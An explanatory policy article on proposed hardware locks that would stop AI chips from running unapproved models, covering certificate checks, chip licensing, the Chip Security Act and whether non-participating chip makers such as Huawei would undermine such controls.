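# Chip Makers Outside a Licensing Regime and the Limits of Hardware Locks on AI Models

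## What a hardware lock on AI models is and who would have to build it

A hardware lock on AI models is a mechanism, built into a computer chip or the software that operates it, that prevents the chip from running any AI model an authority has not approved. No chip maker ships one. The idea has drawn interest because developers now publish capable models as files that anyone can download, and nobody can recall a file once copies exist. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies know how to make, so a lock built into them might restrict people whom rules for publishers don't reach.

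Under proposals for such a lock, American and allied companies would build it, above all Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Moore Threads also design AI chips, and a US-led rule would not require them to include a lock. How much that gap matters depends on what the lock checks, which devices must have it, and who controls the steps in making a chip.

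### Chips, weights and downloaded models

Today's AI models are neural networks, each consisting of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input such as a typed question. Training adjusts the weights little by little using enormous amounts of text and other data. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers, and an AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many of these operations at the same time. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. The graphics card in a gaming computer can also run AI models, though it has much less memory for weights than a data-center GPU.

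Two layers of software connect the user's programs to the chip. Firmware is low-level code that the maker puts on the device. The driver runs on the computer and passes work to the chip. A lock could be built into either layer or into the chip's circuits.

Most people use AI through a hosted service, sending requests to the developer's servers, where the weights stay. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes several points at which the developer can then intervene. Developers train models to be reluctant to help with harmful requests, and they screen what users send and what the model returns. They also monitor activity across many exchanges, which is how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, detected the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by an AI system. In 2026 the White House also evaluated Anthropic's Fable and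 Mythos models before they returned to public use.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The download includes the model's trained-in reluctance, but the new owner can remove it by fine-tuning, a short further round of training. The screening and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies. American review before release does not help much either, since most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The remaining place for a control is the hardware that runs the model. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that people can freely copy data and algorithms around the world, whereas a supplier can deny someone hardware because it is a physical resource.

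### How a lock would check a model

The LessWrong post proposes that a GPU not load a model's weights unless the model comes with a safety certificate. It compares this to HTTPS, the system behind the padlock in a web browser. A website gets a certificate from a recognized authority, such as Let's Encrypt, and browsers warn visitors about sites without a valid one.

Certificates of this kind rest on digital signatures. An authority keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign a file. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since, but cannot produce a new signature. The post leaves the cryptography open; a standard design would go like this:

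1. A developer submits a model to the authority, which tests it against a safety standard.
2. If the model passes, the authority computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it. The signed fingerprint is the certificate, and the developer distributes it with the model.
3. When someone tries to load the model, the chip or its driver computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the certificate. It checks the signature with a copy of the authority's public key, which the chip maker has stored where the owner cannot change it.
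4. If everything matches, the weights load and inference can begin. If the certificate is missing, or if even one weight has changed, the load fails.

The parallel with HTTPS is imperfect because a check in a GPU restrains the GPU's owner, who may want to defeat it and has physical access to the device. Browser users have good reason to leave the HTTPS check on, since it protects them.

For that reason the post proposes putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running programs on its GPUs, which is deep enough that owners could not easily get around it. New Nvidia GPUs generally work only with recent versions of CUDA, so a check added to the next version would in time cover the hardware best suited to large new models. Older GPUs would stay unlocked, and their owners could still link many of them together to run a big model, though at greater cost and lower efficiency.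 One commenter would rather have the check in the chip itself, as in Apple's phones, whose chips reject software that Apple has not signed. Some Nvidia GPUs already have a related feature, remote attestation, which lets the chip prove to a distant party what software it is running. Outside experts have had far less time to attack Nvidia's version than Apple's.

Step 1 poses harder problems. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is safe, so the post suggests certifying only the original published versions of models, assuming their developers built in reasonable safeguards, and rejecting altered copies. That would also reject the harmless fine-tuned models that researchers and hobbyists make every day, so the post narrows the rule to models above a danger threshold, such as ASL-3, Anthropic's level for models that need stronger protection against misuse. The driver would then have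 to recognize a dangerous model that has no certificate and might be disguised, even though the driver receives only blocks of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. The post does not address this problem. Its author built a prototype on a security feature of AMD's processors, because CUDA is closed to outsiders, and considers the commercial side the larger obstacle, since Nvidia has little reason to limit what its customers can run.

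### Licenses for chips and their owners

An earlier proposal from the same family would instead use drivers to control operators of large GPU installations. The chip would work only with a driver signed by the chip maker, and the driver would need a token, a small signed file that names one device and an expiry date. Regulators would supply tokens to companies that report their large training runs and open their data centers to audits. If a company refused, its GPUs would become useless when the tokens expired. Staff could carry tokens by hand into a facility with no internet connection. Small installations would mostly escape the audits.

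*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a security module in each data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, but not for a smuggler or an owner who refused a legally required inspection. CNAS would apply this mainly to data-center chips and sees a place for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs only if those come under export controls.

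O'Gara and colleagues describe the cryptography of such a scheme under the name of offline licensing. It has three working parts:

- The license is a signed file that permits a set amount of computation. It carries the identity number of one chip, so the owner cannot use it on another, and a serial number that must be higher than that of the last license used, so nobody can spend it twice.
- A meter on the chip counts the work done. The count could be of arithmetic operations, of data moved to memory or simply of clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify.
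- When the allowance runs out, a throttle slows the chip or shuts it down until a new license arrives.

Intel already uses a similar lock in its On Demand program, which requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a processor they own.

The safety certificate is the only one of these designs that restricts models. The signed driver restricts operators, and the two licensing schemes restrict chips and therefore their holders. A chip with a valid operating license would still run a forbidden model. A regulator could require owners to promise to run only approved models before it renews a license, and attestation might help an owner prove that it had kept the promise, but the regulator would then be enforcing the rule against the owner after the fact.

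A lock meant to stop people from running downloaded models has to cover more devices, and reach much smaller buyers, than a lock meant to control training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, sometimes only one. O'Gara and colleagues direct their mechanisms at frontier developers, who train with more than 100,000 high-end chips at a time. They think governing those few companies is both more feasible and more desirable than governing the many startups and academic groups that use the same hardware.

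All of these schemes need an authority to decide who or what gets approval. That authority and its rules make up the licensing regime. The authority could be a national agency, an international body or the chip makers themselves. CNAS notes that the commercial versions of these security features were not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection.

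### The Chip Security Act

The nearest thing to a hardware mandate in the United States is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill. American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around them by buying chips through shell companies in third countries. The bill would require a check that an exported chip is roughly where its owner says it is, known as location verification, but would not restrict what the chip runs.

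In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, one of the sponsors, offered a full text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Low-tech methods would qualify, including periodic on-site audits or attestations from an American-headquartered company that controls the chips. The department could choose different methods for different regions and companies.

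The most technical option is a ping, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and the chip signs its reply with its own private key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives *t* seconds after the server sends the challenge, the chip can be no farther away than *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server, and using several servers narrows the area. Delaying the replies only makes the chip look farther away, but an owner who managed to extract the private key could have another device answer from the approved location. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says that a software update would be enough to add the function. The ping would not disable a chip found in the wrong country.

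Under the bill, nothing in the section may be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Supporters often describe this as a ban on kill switches, but it limits only what the law orders, and chip makers remain free to build them. Some critics still think the legislation could lead to chips being disabled. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a clause in the Senate bill that called for a study of ways to modify the function of illicitly acquired chips. A marked-up House version, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* of July 2025, includes the same item and another on "workload verification methods", which would have come closer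 to checking what a chip computes. Huizenga's 2026 text contains neither item.

Consumer graphics cards fall outside the mandate. The July 2025 draft defines covered chips by their export-control numbers, which could include a powerful gaming card, but it lets the Commerce Department narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centers. The 2026 text goes further and does not direct the department to require anything for chips that are not designed or marketed for that use. It also does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, so an American running a downloaded model at home would not notice the law.

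One provision would require the Commerce Department to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if export-control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that the rules do not cover. So the drafters planned for the possibility that unregulated competitors would make even a location check self-defeating, though it takes nothing away from an honest buyer.

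The bill has moved slowly and lost some force. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the first mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 allowed a year. It also required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas Huizenga's June text ties the duty to whatever the department has recommended. The committee approved the bill a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The administrative burden would be light, at ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031, as estimated in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). An authority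 that had to test and certify AI models would be a much larger undertaking.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment.

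In December 2026 the measure was close to passage but not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on the bill that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Their article gives no details of the tracking rules, which may differ from Huizenga's June text.

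### Who makes AI chips

A company such as Nvidia designs chips and writes their firmware and drivers, but hires a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, to manufacture them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor, comes from a third set of companies, and a shortage of it limits how many AI chips anyone can finish. Foundries and memory makers depend on a few suppliers of production equipment, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the finest circuit patterns.

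| Step | Leading companies in the US and allied countries | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design, firmware and drivers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google (US) | Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon |
| Manufacture (foundry) | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Production equipment | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (US) | Naura, AMEC |

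The chip's designer would have to build the lock, since it controls the circuits, firmware and driver. Huizenga's text likewise places no duty on a company that only fabricates chips. A US-led regime would probably include the companies in the first column. CNAS argues that a small number of allied countries could coordinate to put its mechanisms into all cutting-edge AI chips, and names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the partners to approach. The Chinese designers would be outside the regime unless Beijing joined, although allied control of foundries, memory and equipment might still limit how many chips they could make.

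An outside supplier is any chip maker that does not build in the lock, whatever its country, so the term covers an exempt American startup but not a Chinese company that adopted the lock. Outside suppliers can weaken a lock through leakage, the share of the blocked use that moves to unlocked chips instead of stopping. They can also cause market loss, the sales that makers of locked chips lose to them. Market loss includes sales to buyers with no interest in forbidden models. For example, a hospital that buys unlocked Chinese chips because it does not want a lock controlled by a foreign regulator in its servers adds to market loss but not to leakage. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a worry that even location tracking could push foreign customers toward Huawei.

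## The case that outside suppliers would defeat the lock

Critics who think outside suppliers would defeat a hardware lock make two arguments. The first is that people who want forbidden models would get their chips from those suppliers. The second is that ordinary customers would switch to them too, so licensed chip makers would lose market share. These arguments rest on different facts, though writers often mix them.

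### The leakage argument

The premises are:

1. Some people want to run models that the licensing regime forbids, and they can download the weights. (Empirical, and hardly in dispute.)
2. Outside suppliers make chips that run those models well enough for these people's purposes. (Empirical.)
3. These people can buy or rent enough of the chips at a price they will pay, without the authorities stopping them. (Empirical.)
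4. Most of them would do so rather than give up. (Empirical.)
5. A lock is worth its costs only if it stops a large part of the use it forbids. (A value judgment.)

If all five hold, the lock fails. The argument is stronger because of who the lock has to stop. A criminal group that expects to extort millions from hospitals can spend far more time and money on evasion than a curious student can. If the lock discouraged the student but not the group, it could stop most of the people attempting forbidden use and still prevent little harm.

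Most writing on this subject concerns chip exports, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) applies the argument to the use of models. Ball argues that on-chip controls against malicious use could push AI into "a kind of underground market" because capable models already run on consumer hardware. Ball also expects a capability that is expensive now to cost about a tenth as much within 12 months, because algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year while computing gets cheaper. At that rate, a few weaker chips might soon run a model as capable as one that needs a rack of data-center chips this year, so outside suppliers would not have to match Nvidia's best products. This would matter less if the regime covered only the newest and largest models.

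Someone can run a forbidden model without owning a chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that Chinese developers can rent powerful chips from American cloud companies instead of importing them. A user facing a hardware lock could likewise rent unlocked chips from a data center in a country outside the regime, without having to buy chips or get them through customs.

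Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to informal tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules, where "oversight is minimal", and the authorities lose sight of activity they could once partly audit. Gomes also quotes Sastry and colleagues, who list "using non-controlled chips" among the short-term ways around controls on computing.

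Gomes offers two kinds of evidence that people do move. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is weak support for the leakage argument because opening a forbidden website takes much less effort than finding an unlocked chip. Chip smuggling is a closer parallel. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

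The smuggling figures show that determined buyers will take legal risks and pay middlemen to get Nvidia chips, even though Huawei was selling AI chips legally in China. Short supply may partly explain this, but the smuggling still suggests that many buyers did not consider the legal chips a full substitute. This is the weak point of the leakage argument.

Gomes opposes restrictions on open-weight models and recommends governing the hardware instead, but one of its warnings supports critics of locks. The paper would start with three modest rules: chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only in registered installations, and chips would have to check in periodically. It warns that overly demanding chip rules will cause false alarms and compliance costs that "push users toward ungoverned alternatives". A lock that rejects every uncertified model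 is much stricter than the three proposed rules, so it is reasonable to extend the warning to such a lock, though Gomes does not.

False alarms would create legitimate demand for unlocked chips. A university lab whose harmless fine-tuned model fails the certificate check has a good reason to buy a chip without the lock. Labs and small companies in this position could support a legal market for unlocked hardware, with resellers, spare parts and well-tested software. Criminals could then buy from the same market.

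Some supporters of hardware controls accept part of this argument. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* relies on Nvidia's dominance and does not discuss other countries' chip makers. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, the 2023 post that proposed signed drivers and expiring tokens, drew an objection about who would control the tokens. Its author replied that other countries could have their own agencies, but that it would take "international agreements to stop 'jailbroken' hardware from being the default". Jailbroken hardware is hardware whose owner has removed the restrictions, whereas chips from an outside supplier would come without them.

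### The market-loss argument

This argument concerns buyers who may never want to run a forbidden model:

1. Many buyers, especially outside the United States, would see the lock as giving a foreign government a hold over their computers. (Empirical.)
2. Enough of them would mind to accept a chip that is slower, more expensive or harder to program. (Empirical, and the most uncertain premise.)
3. Outside suppliers can make enough chips that are good enough for these buyers' ordinary work. (Empirical.)
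4. A lock restricts only the chips that contain it. (True by definition.)
5. Extra sales help outside suppliers improve their next chips, which attracts more buyers. (Empirical.)

The locked share of the world's chips would therefore shrink, perhaps faster each year. The number of locked chips could still grow, because the whole market is growing.

Wessner and Sharma, writing for CSIS, make the fullest case. They argue that controls built into American chips would let foreign suppliers "present themselves as more neutral alternatives". They expect companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, "not necessarily because of technical superiority" but because their products would appear to carry fewer political constraints. They also expect the controls to help China's effort to develop its own chips. Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments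 in Biren and Moore Threads, and it could present even a limited tracking rule as American overreach, both at home and to nonaligned countries.

Wessner and Sharma draw their main parallel from the arms trade. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland recently dropped or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried that the US could control it through its software. Wessner and Sharma also mention rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy, so the case doesn't show how much the software concern mattered. A government choosing a jet it will fly for decades also has more reason to worry about foreign control than a company buying servers it will replace in a few years. Wessner and Sharma also cite the Clipper chip, a failed American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access.

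The European part of this forecast depends on which countries join the regime, and CNAS hopes the Netherlands will. If European governments and Israel adopted the lock, their chip makers would no longer be outside suppliers. The main alternative for buyers who left Nvidia to avoid foreign control might then be Chinese, and some of these buyers would distrust Beijing at least as much as Washington.

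The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that countries may turn to "alternative suppliers, including Chinese firms", partly because locks would reduce performance. Extra components, power use and processing would make chips slightly slower, and a small loss adds up across a large data center. The group also criticizes the offline licenses proposed by RAND, an American research organization, and the similar mechanisms proposed by CNAS, because an attacker who found a way to exploit them could disable American chips and the systems that depend on them. A hospital or power company might therefore avoid a locked chip even if it fully trusted the US government.

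In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". He compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Reber accepted features such as remote wiping on a phone, since they are optional and the user controls them. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that Nvidia was under pressure at the time from both American lawmakers, some of whom wanted backdoors, and Chinese officials, who alleged that its chips already had them.

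Transformer reports that Nvidia thinks backdoors and tracking pose the same problem because both would make overseas customers trust it less, which could threaten its market share. The article adds that Huawei and other Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale when it was published in 2025. Reber does not mention Huawei or predict that customers will leave.

The strength of the argument also depends on how long a lock takes to develop and spread. Hardware controls are practical only while a few companies dominate chip manufacturing, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks that period is ending. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years. The most demanding mechanisms would then need another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari expects the dominance to last about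 that long. Ansari also lists concerns about national sovereignty among the main threats to this kind of regulation. If distrust of locked chips sent money to new suppliers during those years, the dominance could end sooner.

Hardware controls might also increase sales. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that they could reduce the need for broad export controls, which would give chip makers more customers. Gomes makes a similar case for selling governed chips in now-restricted markets. A buyer in a country that cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips might gladly accept a locked one. But a French bank that can already buy the same chip without a lock gains nothing from this, so the net effect on sales would depend on how many buyers of each kind there are.

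### From location checks to model locks

Of these sources, only Ball's paper discusses a lock that refuses unapproved models. CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote about an early version of the Chip Security Act, and Reber wrote about switches that could remotely disable a GPU without its owner's knowledge. Applying their objections to a model lock is therefore an inference.

The case against a model lock should be stronger in one respect than the case against a location check, because a model lock would restrict honest buyers and a location check does not. An authority could decide which models a foreign university, company or ministry could use. A US-led authority might delay approval of a model that another government had paid to develop, or reject a Chinese open-weight model that thousands of companies already relied on. Those companies would have a practical reason to buy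 unlocked chips, whatever they thought of American power.

Other objections are weaker. A chip can check a certificate without an internet connection, so it need not reveal its location or contact an outside server, which critics of location checks say attackers could exploit. The check could also be public, unlike a secret backdoor. Buyers who used only approved models might rarely notice it.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate, and its public statements on related questions deserve some caution. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Representative Foster told reporters that Nvidia representatives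 had said the company could track its chips but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America. Still, Nvidia probably knows better than most outsiders what its customers will tolerate.

The 2023 signed-driver proposal predicted that Nvidia would accept even onerous rules if they made it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. That would make sense if every competitor had to follow the rules. But if an outside supplier such as Huawei did not, they could put Nvidia at a disadvantage and give the most important company a reason not to cooperate.

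### Why either argument could hold alone

A simple formula shows how the two effects differ. Let *s* be the share of forbidden use that would take place on locked chips if nobody tried to avoid the lock. Let *λ* be the leakage from that share. The share of all forbidden use that the lock prevents is then

*P* = *s*(1 − *λ*).

Leakage raises *λ*. Market loss can lower *s*, because more of the chips that people already have at hand are unlocked. With invented numbers:

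| Situation | *s* | *λ* | Forbidden use prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little of either | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Heavy leakage, little market loss | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Heavy market loss, little leakage | 30% | 10% | 27% |

The lock could fail even if outside suppliers took little of the market, because the people it is meant to stop may be few. If 20,000 people around the world wanted to run forbidden models, each could buy one unlocked graphics card from an outside supplier. Nvidia, which sells millions of GPUs, would lose a very small share of its sales, but the lock would have failed against almost everyone it was meant to stop.

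Outside suppliers could instead sell only complete racks of servers to governments and large telecom companies. A small criminal group would struggle to buy one, so leakage would be low. But if many of these buyers switched, their employees and any hackers who broke into their systems would find unlocked chips without having looked for them. American companies could also lose enough sales that Congress repealed the lock while it was still working well. The Chip Security Act amendment of June 2026 already allows a waiver on partly similar grounds, though it requires only a location check.

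Leakage and market loss also need different remedies. Governments could try to reduce leakage by policing small sales, imports and rentals of unlocked chips. That would do little to reassure a foreign ministry that distrusts the lock, which would want a say in who controls it. Over time, though, market loss would probably increase leakage, because data centers eventually sell or rent out their older equipment, and a large customer base gives programmers a reason to make popular models run well on a new brand of chip. A forbidden user who could not find a usable unlocked chip in the first year of the lock might find one easily in the fifth.

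## The case that a lock without Chinese makers can still work

Both of those arguments assume that somebody can supply enough unlocked chips that people want to use, which supporters of hardware controls doubt. Competitive AI chips can be made in only a few factories, most of them owned by companies in countries allied with the United States. If those governments required a lock, nearly all the best new chips would have one, whether or not Beijing agreed. Chinese makers could still sell chips without it, but the lock may still be worth having. If unlocked chips were scarce, slow and hard to buy abroad, many people who wanted to run forbidden models would give up or wait, and the authorities could concentrate on the rest.

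### How few companies would have to agree

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, turns this idea into a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield argues that AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, restricts goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only five governments would have to participate actively. Competitors would struggle to catch up because this supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

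The agreement would grow in stages. Members would first register every top AI chip, and reports from six companies would be enough to begin. Next they would record who is responsible for each chip and audit some holders at random. Because member countries make all the latest chips, they could then require security features in the hardware, such as a renewable certificate similar to CNAS's operating license. Finally, members would refuse to sell large numbers of chips to countries without approved rules for advanced AI. Belfield thinks stockpiles would not protect those countries for long, because AI chips go out of date within years or even months.

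O'Gara and colleagues also base their argument on the dominance of TSMC, Nvidia and ASML. They add that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules could cover those chips without affecting other electronics. CNAS bases its argument on the same small group of countries and expects on-chip controls to be "of limited effectiveness without international buy-in".

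These proposals are mainly about large training runs, and Belfield would mostly leave small-scale computing alone. A lock against downloaded models would have to cover gaming cards and probably the better laptops too. The supply argument would still hold, because TSMC and Samsung also make processors for those devices, but the lock would affect far more than one chip in 400,000. The argument about stockpiles would be weaker, because someone who already has a dangerous model can keep running it on the same old chip for years, while a company that trains new models needs new chips to keep up.

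### A rule at the foundry

A voluntary lock could fail even if nobody used Chinese chips. If Nvidia adopted one, AMD and Intel could decline to. AMD's AI chips are made in the same TSMC factories as Nvidia's, and ordinary shops sell its graphics cards. For most people who wanted to run a forbidden model, AMD would be a much more convenient source of unlocked chips than Huawei.

CNAS proposes encouraging companies to develop the necessary features by promising them access to export markets. The Commerce Department could, for example, agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or relax its presumption of denial for sales to lower-risk customers in China. This would appeal more to a company with large foreign sales at stake than to a startup that sells mainly to Americans. In January 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave away part of this reward in its *Revision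 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips going to China. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale, so it gave no company a reason to design a lock into its next chip.

A rule at the foundry would take the choice of whether to include a lock away from chip designers. If TSMC and Samsung were barred from manufacturing AI chips without a lock, AMD would have to include one, as would Korean and Japanese designers and the European and Israeli companies that Wessner and Sharma of CSIS expect to benefit as politically neutral suppliers. These companies can design an unlocked chip without anyone's permission, but they need a factory to make it. If the rule also covered Intel's factories, the main remaining manufacturer of advanced chips would be SMIC in China, and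 SMIC and its customers would be the main outside suppliers. In the earlier formula, *P* = *s*(1 − *λ*), a foundry rule would raise *s*, the share of forbidden use that starts out on locked chips.

The United States already has a foundry rule, though for a different purpose. It relies on the foreign direct product rule, by which Washington claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes Chinese buyers who used shell companies and false specifications to get restricted chips. In response, BIS told foundries to presume that any processor they make with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip. They then need a license to ship it anywhere in the world, unless one of these exceptions applies:

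- The designer has BIS's approval. The first list named 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the American startup Cerebras, along with Infineon of Germany, NXP of the Netherlands and Sony of Japan. Other designers from Taiwan and many allied countries can have a provisional status, called "authorized", if they give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.
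- A packaging company on a second approved list, which has 24 names, confirms the same thing.

BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because few of them can make these chips, while designers are much more numerous. It has since narrowed the exceptions but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of a rule that took effect on November 19. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article for the South Korean newspaper ETNews, that designers with a base or parent company in China, Russia or certain other countries can no longer use the two transistor-count exceptions, and that BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the list. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting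 an AI chip into smaller pieces that each stay under the limit.

Allied designers will soon need U.S. approval too. Under BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), they have until December 31, 2026, to apply, and after that an applicant can keep the provisional status for only 180 days. BIS judges applicants on factors such as ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. None of its criteria concern which models a chip will run, but a government that wanted a lock could make one a condition of approval without inventing a new system.

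Checking for the lock would be difficult. BIS found that contracts can bar a foundry from studying a customer's design files, and that the files do not readily show how powerful a chip will be. It chose manufacturing process and transistor count as its tests because the companies involved can verify them. A foundry cannot find a lock by counting transistors, and the designer may not have written a firmware or driver lock by the time the chip leaves the factory. Someone would have to test the finished product and each later update. The foundry rule would still carry a strong penalty, because a designer caught releasing an unlocked driver could lose access to TSMC for its next generation of chips.

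The 30-billion limit would also need to come down, since many cheaper graphics cards fall below it. Export law does not cover a chip that Intel makes in one American state and sells in another, so Congress would probably have to pass a separate law for domestic sales.

Foundries and their governments would bear some of the burden. ETNews already warns in the headline of its article that the November changes, which serve a narrower purpose than a model lock, would harm South Korean foundries and packaging companies. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, allied governments often have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, though most can impose some controls on advanced chips and equipment. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers only partly explains why allies fail to match American controls, and that their willingness and capacity to enforce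 them also matter.

### Levers against Chinese suppliers

A foundry rule would leave Huawei and SMIC's other customers free to sell unlocked chips. Governments have several ways to limit how many of these chips the companies can make or who can use them.

| Lever | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds directly |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | US controls in force; bill to extend them to allies pending | Equipment makers and their service staff |
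| Limits on high-bandwidth memory | US controls issued in December 2024 | Memory makers that depend on American technology |
| Limits on the use of Chinese AI chips | US guidance issued in May 2025 | Buyers, users and suppliers everywhere, at least on paper |
| Import or sales ban on unlocked chips | Hypothetical, as no lock exists | Importers and sellers in the countries that adopt it |

Equipment controls work slowly and affect every customer of a Chinese foundry. Without new machines and spare parts, SMIC cannot easily add production lines or move to finer circuits. The controls do not remove machines already in China or stop Chinese companies such as Naura from building replacements. American rules also leave gaps when allied companies can sell what American companies cannot.

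The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to close those gaps. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency, reports that the bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies have adopted comparable limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend the American controls to their companies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that attaching the bill to the annual defense legislation had made it much more likely to pass. The Dutch government was lobbying to have the bill removed from that legislation.

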